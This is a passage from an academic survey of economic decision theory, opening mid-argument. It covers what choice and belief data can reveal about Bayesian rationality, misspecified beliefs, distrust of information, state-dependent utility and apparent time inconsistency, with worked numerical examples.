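An executive may therefore invest and then pull back whenever the report is unfavourable, which happens two-thirds of the time. She is indifferent at both steps, but the result does not depend on this. If the report is favourable with probability 0.7 in good conditions, she strictly prefers both to invest at first and to stop after bad news, and she still pulls back 65 per cent of the time.

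In the earlier table, 60 of the 100 executives pulled back, so their behaviour would have passed this test. The analyst could detect their mistake only because he knew the market conditions. The same method applies to the employees who earn 3 for completing a task and lose 2 for each round of effort. At most half of them can rationally work for both rounds. Those who do end up with −1 and those who stop after one round end up with at most 1, so if more than half worked both rounds, the average would be negative.

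For the firm that can bet on technology X or Y now or wait, the calculation depends on the discount factor d. De Oliveira and Lamba show that when d is at least 4/5, the largest share of firms that can rationally wait and then bet on X is

3 − 2/d

At d = 0.9 this is 7/9, or about 78 per cent. To reach it, suppose that X and Y are equally likely to succeed and that firms which wait receive a signal. If X will succeed, the signal always points to X. If Y will succeed, it wrongly points to X with probability r. Waiting is worth 5d − rd, and a firm will wait only if this is at least 4, the value of betting now. The largest possible r is therefore 5 − 4/d, which is 5/9 when d is 0.9. At that r, the signal points to X with probability ½ + r/2 = 3 − 2/d.

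The share cannot be higher, because firms could then gain on average by following a deviation rule. Under this rule, a firm that is about to wait bets immediately instead, choosing X with probability (1 + d)/2 and Y otherwise. At d = 0.9, it chooses X 95 per cent of the time. The rule gains 0.4 in either state for a firm that would have waited and bet on X, and loses at most 1.4 for a firm that would have waited and bet on Y. It therefore guarantees an average gain if more than 3.5 firms wait and bet on X for each one that waits and bets on Y. This ratio corresponds to a share of 3.5/4.5, which is the same limit of 7/9.

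De Oliveira and Lamba's introduction describes 3 − 2/d as a limit on the share of firms that wait, but the proof covers only the share that wait and then bet on X. By symmetry, the same limit applies to waiting and then betting on Y, but it does not apply to the total share that waits. When d is at least 4/5 and the odds are even, all firms can rationally wait to learn the answer, and half will then bet on each technology. An analyst estimating d who sees all firms wait and split evenly can therefore conclude only that d is at least 0.8. If 90 per cent wait and then bet on X, d must be at least 2/(3 − 0.9), or about 0.95.

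### Adding a known prior

These limits exist because agents who follow different action sequences may have started with the same action. In a one-shot problem, the frequencies of actions add no further test if the analyst is free to choose the prior. He can rationalise any mixture of actions that are each best under some belief by giving each agent a belief that justifies her action and taking the average of these beliefs as the prior.

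A known prior makes the frequencies informative again. *Revealed Information* (Doval, Eilat and colleagues, 2025) studies an analyst who knows the utility function and the frequency of each action, but not how actions vary with the state. Its main example is a judge who decides whether to release defendants before trial. Suppose she releases a defendant only if the probability of reoffending is at most 0.3, detains one only if it is at least 0.3, and releases 80 per cent. Her beliefs must average to the prior, which is the share of all defendants who would reoffend. That average cannot be more than 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.44, or less than 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. If half of all defendants would reoffend, the analyst can conclude, without learning which ones, that no information about individual defendants could justify her decisions.

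In general, let Q(a) be the set of beliefs under which action a is optimal. The analyst can rationalise the frequencies f(a) with prior p if and only if he can choose a belief q_a from each Q(a) such that

p(ω) = Σ_a f(a) q_a(ω) for every state ω

Checking every possible choice of beliefs might never end, so Doval and colleagues look for an equivalent finite list of inequalities. One kind concerns beliefs. Suppose a gambler bets on one of three horses and wins 1 if her horse wins. She bets on each horse one-third of the time. Whenever she bets on a horse, she must give it a probability of at least 1/3, so its prior probability must be at least 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

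Another kind concerns payoffs. Information can change which of two actions looks better, but the average difference between their expected utilities must stay the same as under the prior. Suppose the favourite has a prior probability of 0.7 and the other two horses 0.15 each. All three probabilities exceed 1/9, but the gambler's bets are still irrational. When she bets on another horse, she can give the favourite a probability of at most 1/2, since otherwise she would have bet on the favourite. Even if she is certain of the favourite whenever she bets on it, her average probability for the favourite is at most (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = 2/3, which is below the prior of 0.7.

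Doval and colleagues prove that these two kinds of inequality are sufficient for the data to be rationalisable when there are at most three states. With more states, they are still necessary but not always sufficient. The paper gives complete lists of inequalities for some larger problems, including all those with two actions. It does not cover the case where the utility function is also free, because a constant utility function would again fit any frequencies.

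### Why the agents need independent information

Suppose all 100 chief executives invest in the same industry and read the same news. An encouraging report persuades all of them to invest, and a later report persuades all of them to pull back. Each has acted rationally, yet 100 per cent of them pulled back, well above two-thirds.

The two-thirds limit applies to the probability, before any news arrives, that an executive will pull back. An analyst can estimate this probability from a population only if good and bad news average out across its members. If they all share the same news, he learns no more from 100 executives than from one. De Oliveira and Lamba therefore assume that signals are independent across agents when interpreting these results as tests of a population. Without this assumption, the analyst can conclude only that nobody should follow a truly dominated sequence, which he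 could already conclude from the test for a single agent.

The agents don't all need the same kind of information. Some executives may receive accurate reports and others vague ones, but if no group exceeds the limit, neither does the population as a whole. The executives do all need to have the utility function the analyst assumes. The assumption of independence is hard to check, since companies in the same market often respond to the same events. A high share of abandoned projects across many unrelated industries would be much stronger evidence of irrationality than the same share in one industry during one recession.

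### Agents who learn from the same news

Shared information can also help the analyst, who can compare how different agents react to it. Deb and Renou (2021), in *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning*, imagine two employers who read the same six applications. Each applicant's productivity is either high or low, and both employers want to interview only highly productive people. They may differ in how much they mind wasting an interview or missing a good candidate, so each invites an applicant if the probability of high productivity is above the employer's own threshold. The analyst knows neither the thresholds nor the probabilities.

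| Applicant | Does employer 1 invite? | Does employer 2 invite? |
|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Man 2 | Yes | No |
| Man 3 | No | No |
| Woman 1 | No | No |
| Woman 2 | No | Yes |
| Woman 3 | Yes | Yes |

Only employer 1 invites man 2, and only employer 2 invites woman 2. If the employers agree about each applicant's prospects, the first result implies that employer 1 has the lower threshold, and the second implies the opposite. No pair of fixed thresholds then fits the decisions on both applicants, whatever the applications contained.

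Deb and Renou prove that this pattern, in which two agents make opposite choices on one occasion and swap them on another, is the only one that the model rules out. If it never occurs, then for any two employers, one invites everyone whom the other invites. The analyst can therefore rank the employers from least to most demanding, give them thresholds in that order, and choose a probability for each applicant that falls between the thresholds of those who said yes and those who said no. (The theorem requires choices to be strictly optimal. Otherwise he could make every employer indifferent about every applicant.)

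Taken separately, the decisions about men fit the model with a higher threshold for employer 2, and the decisions about women fit it with a higher threshold for employer 1. The employers may therefore apply different standards to men and women, which Deb and Renou call suggestive evidence of taste-based discrimination. The evidence is only suggestive because the employers may have drawn different conclusions from the same application. An analyst who allows them unrestricted private information can rationalise any decisions, even if both employers have the same threshold.

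Deb and Renou also consider an intermediate case, in which agents always agree whether news is good or bad but may disagree about how strong it is. If the state never changes, two agents who make opposite choices in one period still cannot swap them in the next, because one would have to become more optimistic while the other became less so. If the state can change over time, all choices are possible.

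The test with shared information does not depend on whether the employers formed their shared beliefs by Bayes' rule. Whenever some sequence of shared beliefs fits the data, the analyst can invent signals that would produce it through Bayesian updating. The data can therefore refute the claim that agents share their beliefs and have stable preferences, but they cannot show whether the agents update correctly.

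### Which of two decision makers is better informed?

A government chooses a policy, the opposition recommends another, and the public sees only the results of the government's choice. Babichenko (2026, *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals*) asks whether the public could eventually work out which of the two is better informed. One agent counts as better informed if she knows everything the other knows and something more that sometimes leads to a better choice.

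Suppose first that the government and the opposition are both honest. A safe policy is worth 2, and a risky one is worth 3 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails, so the risky policy is better if its chance of success is above one half. The table describes two possible worlds, each with three equally likely situations. It shows the chance of success as each side sees it.

| | World 1: government | World 1: opposition | World 2: government | World 2: opposition |
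|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the safe policy | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only the opposition prefers the risky policy | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Both prefer the risky policy | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

When the government and the opposition disagree, the risky policy would succeed 80 per cent of the time in world 1, where the opposition is better informed, but only 40 per cent of the time in world 2, where the government is better informed. In both worlds the government chooses the safe policy whenever they disagree, so the public never sees how the risky policy would have done. The public sees the same recommendations equally often in both worlds, and the risky policy succeeds 80 per cent of the time when the government tries it, so the public cannot tell the two worlds apart, however much data it has.

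Babichenko then supposes that both sides care only about winning the public's test. The paper concentrates on scoring tests, which score each combination of choice, recommendation and result, and pick a winner from the average. If one side acts after seeing what the other has chosen, no scoring test can always identify the better-informed side, even with only two policies and the same conditions in every period. In politics, the opposition usually responds to what the government has already done. It may know that the government was wrong to play safe, but it cannot prove this, because nobody sees what the risky policy would have achieved.

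There is an exception when one policy is safe, the other is risky, and the opposition has to speak first. A better-informed government can then choose the risky policy whenever it knows that the opposition has misjudged that policy, and the result will show who was right.

If both sides choose at the same time, a scoring test exists, but it rewards strange behaviour. With two policies, the government gains the value of the result if the opposition recommended the same policy, and loses that value otherwise. The government therefore tries to match the opposition, while the opposition tries to avoid a match. To avoid losing on average, the government must choose each policy with a probability inversely proportional to its expected value, which means choosing the better policy less often. It can do this if it knows everything the opposition knows, and it then passes because a tie counts as a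 win for the government. If the opposition knows more, it can exploit the government's errors and win.

The public can lose a great deal. If everyone knows that one policy is worth 9 and the other 1, the government chooses the better policy only 10 per cent of the time. Babichenko proves that, with two policies and simultaneous choices, no scoring test that identifies the better-informed side can guarantee the public more than a coin toss would, which is half of what the government could have achieved.

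Other tests can do better when the two sides choose simultaneously. The public could score them only in periods 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and give the government a small reward for good results in the other periods. The public would then identify the better-informed side with a probability as close to 1 as it liked, and lose almost nothing in the long run. It is still not known whether a more complicated test could identify the better-informed side when one side moves first.

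The difficulty largely disappears if the two sides say more than which policy they prefer. The public could ask both to forecast the result of the policy the government chooses, and compare their squared errors over time. The better-informed side would win, because everyone can see the results of the chosen policy. Letting the two sides take turns in government would also work, since the public could then compare what each achieved.

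## What if the agent is wrong about how its information is produced?

The population tests assume that agents know how often each kind of news will arrive, as well as that they follow Bayes' rule. The two-thirds limit on chief executives who invest and then pull back exists because an executive who expected bad news more often than that would never have invested. If executives wrongly expected good news half the time, they might well all invest even when bad news arrives more than two-thirds of the time.

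### Posteriors that average to the prior

The extra assumption is easiest to see in beliefs. The walker with the radio reaches a posterior for rain of 0.6 on 35 mornings in 100 and 9/65 on the rest. Her average posterior is 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.65 × 9/65 = 0.3, the same as her prior. In general,

Σ_s Pr(s) q(ω | s) = p(ω) for every state ω

where Pr(s) is the overall probability of signal s. *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (2020) calls this the martingale condition. If she expected the radio to make her more confident of rain on average, she should be more confident already.

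A Bayesian agent always satisfies this condition under the signal probabilities she believes in. An analyst tests it using the actual signal frequencies, and so assumes that the agent's probabilities match them.

Suppose 100 chief executives each have a separate project and think good and bad market conditions equally likely. Each commissions a consultant's report, and after reading it all 100 think good conditions 90 per cent likely. The average posterior is 0.9 and the prior was 0.5, so the executives fail the test. Yet each may have updated correctly if she believed that her consultant would be right nine times in ten, whatever the conditions. She would then have expected favourable and unfavourable reports equally often. Bayes' rule takes her from 0.5 to 0.9 after a favourable report and would have taken her to 0.1 after an unfavourable one, but every report is favourable because the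 consultants flatter their clients.

Economists call such beliefs misspecified, meaning that they follow Bayes' rule but rest on a wrong view of how signals arise. An analyst who sees only the beliefs cannot tell these executives from others who know that consultants flatter but become too optimistic anyway.

### What do subjects think the experimenter is doing?

Laboratory experiments raise the same difficulty. In *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, Shmaya and Yariv (2016) point out that an analyst of laboratory data tests both a theory of how people decide and a guess about what the subjects think the experiment is. They show that if subjects may believe anything about the experiment, every pattern of behaviour is consistent with standard updating, including patterns that look like overconfidence or a refusal to change one's mind. For example, a subject who hardly reacts to strong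 evidence might suspect that the experimenter picked it to mislead her.

The theory becomes testable when the design limits what subjects can reasonably suspect. Shmaya and Yariv suggest generating the information during the experiment. Subjects who watch the experimenter draw a red ball from the bag have less to suspect than subjects who hear that she drew one earlier and may wonder why she is telling them.

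If the design ensures that subjects know which signals can occur, though they may still misjudge how often, the prior must be a weighted average of the posteriors that arise, with every weight above zero. With two states, if anyone's belief moves, some people must become more confident of the first state and others less confident. The 100 executives fail this test because nobody became less confident. They would have passed if 99 had moved to 0.9 and one to 0.1, because they could all have expected the two outcomes to be equally likely.

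Subjects seem to form their own views of an experiment. Bland and Rosokha (2021) compared how people learn when they know the odds behind an uncertain process and when they do not. They estimated that most subjects followed Bayes' rule in both cases, but found strong evidence that subjects' initial beliefs did not match what the experimenters had told them about the process. An analyst who put the stated odds into Bayes' rule could therefore have wrongly concluded that some subjects updated their beliefs incorrectly.

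### How little Bayes' rule requires

Molavi (2021), in *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism*, works out what remains testable if agents may hold any view of their signals that does not exclude the ones they actually receive. He gives the analyst every other advantage. The analyst observes beliefs directly, without having to infer them from actions, and he sees a large population of identical agents with independent signals. He knows their common prior p and the average m of their posteriors. Molavi proves that the beliefs are consistent with Bayesian updating if and only if there is a number c such that

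m(E) ≤ c p(E) for every event E

The average posterior probability of an event can exceed its prior probability by any factor, as long as one finite bound on that factor holds for all events. With finitely many states, such a bound exists whenever the average posterior gives zero probability to every state that the prior rules out. If the prior gives each of these states positive probability, the bound always exists, so no distribution of posteriors can refute Bayesian updating.

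One half of the proof follows from Bayes' rule, which can multiply a state's probability by at most 1/Pr(s). For the other half, Molavi uses a suitable c above 1 to construct a view of the signals that explains the data.

1. The agents believe that, with probability 1/c, they will receive one of the signals that actually occur, in the proportions that actually occur.
2. They believe that, with probability 1 − 1/c, they will receive another signal, which in fact never arrives.
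3. That missing signal would have moved them to the posterior (c p − m)/(c − 1). The inequality ensures that this contains no negative probabilities.

Under the agents' own beliefs about how their information is produced, their posteriors now average to (1/c) m + (1 − 1/c)(c p − m)/(c − 1) = p, as Bayesian updating requires. For the executives, c = 2 gives the story about the consultants, in which the executives expected a good report half the time and otherwise a bad one that would have lowered their probability of good conditions to 0.1. With c = 1.8, they expected a good report five times in nine and otherwise proof that conditions were bad.

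Molavi's own example is more extreme. Every agent starts with a belief of 0.5, then a quarter of them move to 0.8 and the rest become certain. If the agents had thought that the two signals behind these changes were the only possible ones, no beliefs could explain the data, because both signals raise the agents' belief. But suppose they gave a probability of 0.3125 to the first signal, 0.25 to the second, and 0.4375 to a third that would have proved the opposite. Then the agents are Bayesians, and none of them received the third signal.

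With infinitely many states, the condition excludes a little more. Suppose the state is a positive whole number, and the prior gives 1, 2, 3, ... the probabilities 2/3, 2/9, 2/27, .... If the average posterior gives them 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ..., the ratio of posterior to prior grows by half at each step and has no upper limit. Agents with these beliefs fail the condition, even though their prior gives every state positive probability.

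Molavi also proves general versions of the two stricter conditions, so readers can compare the assumptions behind them. The averaging condition goes back to Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, and to Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow.

| What agents must know about their signals | Condition on their beliefs | All 100 move from 0.5 to 0.9 | 99 move to 0.9, one to 0.1 | 50 move to 0.9, 50 to 0.1 |
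|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often each signal occurs | The average posterior equals the prior | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Which signals can occur | The prior is an average of the posteriors, with all weights positive | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| That the signals they receive were possible | The average posterior gives no chance to a state the prior excludes | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The first requirement is stricter than it looks if everyone faces the same state, as in Molavi's model. Suppose that on a wet day, 70 of 100 walkers with independent radios hear a forecast of rain. The average posterior for rain across all 100 is about 0.46, well above their prior of 0.3, even though they know exactly how reliable their radios are. They didn't know the day would be wet, so they expected fewer forecasts of rain. An analyst needs data from many separate days to apply the averaging condition fairly.

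### What is left of the tests on actions?

Misspecified beliefs can also explain action sequences that are more common than the two-thirds limit allows. Suppose 100 executives all invest, and each receives her own report after the first round. Each thought good and bad conditions equally likely and expected the report to reveal which it was, so it made sense to start. But the people who write the reports condemn every project, so all 100 executives pull back. Their behaviour is consistent with rationality despite exceeding the limit, and this explanation does not require them to have read the same news.

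The argument extends to any mixture of action sequences that are not truly dominated. For each sequence, the analyst can find an information structure that recommends it with positive probability and that an agent would obey. He then assumes that the agents think any of these structures might be in use and that they see only the recommendations. They still obey, because a deviation rule that gains nothing on average under each structure gains nothing under a mixture of them. The agents now consider every recommendation needed to explain the data possible, so the analyst can assume that the recommendations actually arrive in whatever proportions, and in whatever states, he needs.

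Recording the states therefore doesn't help either. The executives who together lost 20 by investing may have expected good reports more often than they came. An agent who is wrong two times in three when she chooses B may have trusted her evidence for B too much. Caplin and Martin ruled out such explanations by assuming rational expectations.

A truly dominated sequence of actions still cannot be justified, because the agent would expect to gain from the deviation rule whatever she believed about her signals. For example, a firm whose payoff falls to 70 per cent if it waits should bet now, however wrong it is about what it would learn.

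This conclusion holds only if the agent has never received a signal that she thought impossible, because Bayes' rule gives no posterior after such a signal. She must also believe that her actions do not affect what she will hear. A gardener might leave a bed empty because she wrongly thinks that this is the only way to get her soil tested. This mistake about how her information arises can justify a truly dominated sequence. An analyst who wants to allow for such mistakes has to use sure dominance, the stricter condition for information that depends on actions.

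### Does misspecification explain too much?

An analyst who may always add a signal that never came can rationalise almost any behaviour, much as he could when he was free to choose the utility function. Molavi defends this by arguing that beliefs in Savage's theory are purely subjective, so an analyst should judge agents by how they update and not by what they believe. This fits the minimal account of rationality as coherence, but it also means that assuming someone is Bayesian lets us predict almost nothing about how her beliefs will change.

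Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, object to so much freedom. They want the analyst to give a plausible reason why the agent sees her information differently, and to draw out what that reason implies for further data. Their reason is distrust. Let σ(s | ω) be the probability of signal s in state ω according to the official description of the source. The agent believes this description with probability τ, and otherwise suspects that the signal comes from another process, ρ. She applies Bayes' rule with the mixture

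τ σ(s | ω) + (1 − τ) ρ(s | ω)

Noor and Yang illustrate this with a text message asking for money. A relative sends one with probability 2/3 if she needs money and 1/3 if she does not. For an acquaintance, the probabilities are 0.0002 and 0.0001. Both are twice as likely to ask if the need is real, so a recipient who starts at even odds and is sure the message is genuine would put the probability of need at 2/3 in either case. But a scammer always asks for money. If the recipient initially gives a scam a probability of 0.001, her posterior is still about 0.67 for the relative but 0.52 for the acquaintance, because an acquaintance is so unlikely to ask that the request makes her doubt who sent it.

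If an agent completely trusts the official description of her information, making a signal rarer by the same factor in every state leaves her posterior unchanged. Noor and Yang show that if she violates this property but satisfies the other properties of Bayesian updating in their model, her beliefs must follow the formula. The other non-Bayesian rules they review all keep this property, so data could distinguish distrust from them. The theory can also be falsified, because it requires τ and ρ to stay the same when the official description changes, but testing it requires observing how the agent responds to many different sources. Noor and Yang report an experiment by Hu (2026) in which 95 per cent of subjects behaved as if they were not completely confident in the information structure. If that holds elsewhere, analysts who assume full confidence will often mistake doubt for irrationality.

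### Asking agents what they expect to believe

A more direct remedy is to ask agents about their signals before any arrive. Bohren and Hauser (2024), in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*, consider an analyst who observes both an agent's updating rule, which gives the agent's posterior after each signal, and her belief forecast, which gives the probability she assigns beforehand to each posterior.

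An agent's updating rule alone is usually consistent with many beliefs about how the signals are produced. Suppose two executives both start with a belief of 0.5, and both move to 0.9 after a good report, stay at 0.5 after a mixed one and move to 0.1 after a bad one. The first expects these reports with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the second with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. They update identically after every report, but the first expects to learn much more.

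The difference affects what the two executives do before the report arrives. With the usual payoffs, an executive who has invested once expects 1.6 after a good report and 0 after a mixed one. After a bad report, she pulls back and loses 1. Investing is worth 0.24 to the first executive and 0.06 to the second. If starting a project also costs 0.1, only the first will start.

Bohren and Hauser prove that an updating rule and a forecast fit a single, possibly wrong, view of the signals if and only if two conditions hold. The forecast must average to the prior, and the posteriors the agent expects must be the ones that can actually arise. When both hold, the analyst can work out her view exactly. If each signal leads to a different posterior, and r(s) is the forecast probability of the posterior that follows signal s, then she must believe that the probability of s in state ω is

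q(ω | s) r(s) / p(ω)

The first executive therefore thinks a project in good conditions gets a good report with probability 0.9 × 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.72, while the second thinks this probability is 0.18.

Forecasts can also separate the executives who trusted their consultants from those who got carried away. If an executive at 0.5 forecasts an even chance of moving to 0.9 or 0.1, her beliefs are coherent and the consultant misled her. If she forecasts that she will be at 0.9 whatever happens, no view of the signals can justify her. (Strictly, the second condition requires at least a few executives to receive bad reports. Bohren and Hauser regard this assumption as mainly technical, since the probability can be as small as one likes.)

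If an agent accurately forecasts her own beliefs, the averaging condition applies in full again, because her actual posteriors must then average to her prior. People who slant every posterior towards the same state cannot meet this condition if their prior is correct. They may still be Bayesians who are wrong about how their signals are produced, but only if they also mispredict their own beliefs.

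### Learning from experience

An agent should correct some mistaken views on its own as it sees more signals. Suppose an executive is 99 per cent sure that good and bad reports are equally common, but gives a 1 per cent chance to flattery, in which case every report is good. After ten good reports, the executive's probability of flattery rises to about 0.91, and after twenty it is above 0.9999. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the general result that if two agents start with different priors over the possible processes but agree on which events have zero probability, their predictions about all future signals eventually become close. An agent who never ruled out the truth will therefore come to predict about as well as someone who knew it from the start.

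A wrong view is therefore a plausible excuse for a first-time investor, but much less so for one who has read hundreds of reports and still expects half of them to be bad. But if an executive never considered flattery possible, her view may not improve with experience. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (Duraj, 2018) allows for agents like her, whose beliefs can drift further from the true process even though they never see anything their own model rules out.

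Duraj shows how an analyst could detect such beliefs from choices. The analyst needs to record how often the agent picks each option from many different menus, and which state then occurs. Suppose the executive can buy tickets that pay 1 if conditions turn out good, and that she values money at face value. If she buys at any price up to 0.9 but no higher after a good report, her posterior is 0.9. If only half of those tickets pay out, her posterior is 0.4 too high.

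Duraj's method does not require the analyst to know why the executive's beliefs are wrong. She may have a mistaken prior, misread her reports or favour one conclusion. But the analyst cannot tell from the size of the error whether the executive broke Bayes' rule or applied it to a false picture of her consultant. To tell, the analyst would also need to know what the executive had expected to hear.

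## Can beliefs be told apart from preferences?

An executive's decision to invest does not alone show whether she thinks good conditions are likely or cares more about results when conditions are good. Expected utility multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of the result in that state, so an analyst can raise one, lower the other to match, and predict the same choices.

Suppose an analyst thinks an agent gives two states probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Act F has a utility of 10 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, and act G has 0 in state 1 and 30 in state 2. A second analyst thinks the agent considers the states equally likely, but he multiplies every utility in state 1 by 1.6 and every utility in state 2 by 0.4.

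| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst: probabilities | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| First analyst: act F | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| First analyst: act G | 0 | 30 | 6 |
| Second analyst: probabilities | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Second analyst: act F | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Second analyst: act G | 0 | 12 | 6 |

The analysts will agree about every other act too. An act with utilities x and y is worth 0.8x + 0.2y to the first and 0.5 × 1.6x + 0.5 × 0.4y to the second, which is the same number. In general, an analyst can replace a belief p by any belief q that gives every state a positive probability, as long as he also replaces the utility function u by

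v(a, ω) = [p(ω)/q(ω)] u(a, ω) + k(ω)

where k(ω) is any constant for each state. Even an analyst who had seen the agent choose between every possible pair of acts could not tell (p, u) from (q, v).

### When a bet does not reveal a belief

Many pairs of beliefs and utilities can fit the same preferences. Savage derived a single set of probabilities from an agent's preferences only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state, which singles out one pair. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* argues that the agent's choices do not support picking that pair over the others, so Savage's probabilities do not give Bayesian statistics a foundation in behaviour.

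*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) adapts an example that Savage discussed in letters with Robert Aumann. A man is paralysed by a neurological condition and may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, so with the policy she loses $10,000 if he recovers and gains $90,000 if he does not. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both cases, she must think he has a 0.9 chance of recovery. If a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he is well, she must think the chance is 9/11, or about 0.82.

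An analyst who only wants to predict which policies she will buy can use either number. He needs the right one to predict whether she will book a holiday for next summer or to judge whether she is too hopeful. Psychologists who study motivated beliefs often report that people overestimate the chances of events they want. If people value money more when those events happen, their bets will look overconfident even when their beliefs are accurate.

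Paying people to report their beliefs does not avoid the difficulty. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a common method, an agent loses money in proportion to the squared distance between the probabilities she reports and what happens. If the wife thinks the probability of recovery is 1/2, but a dollar is worth twice as much to her with recovery as without it, she does best to report 2/3.

Choices can show whether she ranks sums of money in the same order in both states, but not whether a dollar has the same utility in both. Tsakas argues that economists have often confused these two conditions. Savage told Aumann that the problem was serious, but he would live with it until something better came along.

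Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, tried to derive beliefs and utilities together without Savage's assumption. They added the agent's preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution over the states, and required her actual preferences to be consistent with these. An analyst could ask the wife what she would choose if her husband's chance of recovery were one half. If she would then be only just willing to give up $1 if he recovers to gain $2 if he doesn't, a dollar is worth twice as much to her when he is well, and her indifference about the insurance implies the belief of 9/11.

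*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this method relies on an arbitrary hypothetical probability, so it does not guarantee a unique belief. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) does better by adding preferences over lotteries whose prizes combine a state with an outcome, such as "he recovers and I have $10,000". But no experimenter can offer the wife that lottery, so the analyst has to rely on what she says she would choose, as in Dreier's test for redescribed outcomes. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* argues that any complete solution needs preferences that go beyond choices. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli 2019) disputes the view, held by many theorists, that choices could reveal beliefs only if the agent can influence which state occurs. It also argues that some models of belief are more exposed to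 the problem than others.

Some of the earlier tests with known utility do not require the analyst to separate beliefs from the importance of each state. Suppose he has the chief executive's payoffs right, except that results in good conditions matter twice as much to her as he thinks. A truly dominated sequence remains so, because doubling every utility in one state cannot reverse a comparison within that state. But the limit on how many executives can rationally invest and then pull back rises from two-thirds to four-fifths, because a smaller chance of good conditions now justifies the first investment.

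### A change of mind or a piece of news?

People often make a sensible plan and then do something more enjoyable. Economists commonly attribute this to present focus, a tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week, and about half chose a healthy one. When the researchers unexpectedly let them choose again a week later, only about 20 per cent chose a healthy snack.

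Strack and Taubinsky (2026) argue in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* that these figures do not show that anyone was inconsistent. Suppose each person has a 0.2 chance of feeling overfull on the day. If she does, the healthy snack is worth 5 more to her than the unhealthy one, and otherwise it is worth 1 less. Someone who does not know how she will feel expects the healthy snack to be worth 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 more, so she plans to eat it. If 38 per cent of people do not know and the other 62 per cent do, about half of people plan to eat the healthy snack, because the 38 per cent are joined by the fifth of the 62 per cent who know they will feel overfull. On the day, only the 20 per cent who feel overfull choose it.

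In this story about 30 per cent of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way. (The working paper gives the first figure as 38 per cent, but a fifth of those people are overfull and keep the healthy snack.) The story depends on the numbers 5 and 1, which nobody observed. The choices show which snack a person prefers in each state but not how strongly, so the analyst can assume a strong enough preference in the rarer state for the plan to make sense.

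Strack and Taubinsky then work out which data could reject time consistency. They suppose that the analyst knows how the agent ranks the options at time 0 and the probability of each possible ranking at time 1. The agent knows how likely each state is, and her utility may vary with the state in any way that fits her rankings. The options lie along a line, like the share of a job to do today, and her time 1 preferences are strict and single-peaked, which means that options get worse as they move away from her favourite in either direction. Under these assumptions, the data refute time consistency if and only if, for some options x and y, she prefers x to y at time 0 but prefers y to x with probability 1 at time 1.

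How often she changes her mind therefore makes no difference unless she changes it every time. If she prefers the healthy snack on only one day in 100, she may still plan to eat it, as long as her preference that day is more than 99 times as strong as her preference for the unhealthy one on the other days. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of revised choices that contains the complete reversal their theorem requires.

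Two extensions let the analyst rule out slightly more behaviour. If he knows that her utility is strictly concave at both dates, her ranking at time 0 must also be single-peaked. If the options have no natural order, as with a menu of different meals, he may find a contradiction by comparing lotteries. In one example with six options, the agent's plan favours a random draw from options 2, 4 and 6 over a random draw from 1, 3 and 5, while both of her possible later rankings favour the second draw. No pair of options is reversed in both later rankings, so comparing options two at a time would not reveal the contradiction.

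### One set of choices, many degrees of present focus

Researchers also use revised choices to estimate how present-focused people are. Strack and Taubinsky consider an agent who has to divide one unit of work between two dates. She makes a plan at time 0 and can revise it at date 1. If she does a share x of the work at date 1, her costs at the two dates are θ₁x^γ and θ₂(1 − x)^γ, where θ₁ and θ₂ measure how burdensome effort is on each date, and γ, which the analyst knows, determines how quickly the cost rises. At time 0 she minimises the expected total. At date 1 she minimises the expected value of

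θ₁x^γ + β θ₂(1 − x)^γ

where β is the present-focus parameter. If β is 1 she is time-consistent, if it is below 1 she gives less weight to later effort than she planned to, and if it is above 1 she gives it more.

The analyst sees that she plans to do half the work at date 1, but she actually does 45 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. To estimate β, he has to assume something about what she learned between making the plan and doing the work. All the assumptions in the table fit the data exactly.

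| What she learns between the plan and date 1 | β if γ = 2 | β if γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both burdens, which are independent and equally distributed | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Only the later burden, which is independent of the first | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Only the first burden, which is independent of the later one | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Only the first burden; when it is 1% higher, the later one tends to be 0.5% higher | 0.56 | 0.15 |
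| Only the first burden; when it is 1% higher, the later one tends to be 1.5% higher | 1.53 | 8.17 |

The estimates run from 0.15, which is extreme present focus, to 8.17, which means that she cares about eight times as much about later effort as about effort now. A simpler case shows why the assumption matters. Suppose that γ is 2 and the agent is time-consistent. The first burden is 1, and the later one will be 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 1.8 otherwise, so it also averages 1. She plans to do half the work on each date. Four times in five she then learns that the later date will be easier than average, so she does only 44 per cent of the work at date 1 and looks like a procrastinator. If the first burden varied in this way and the later one were fixed at 1, she would usually do 56 per cent at date 1 and look unusually keen. An analyst who assumes the wrong case will attribute her response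 to new information to her preferences.

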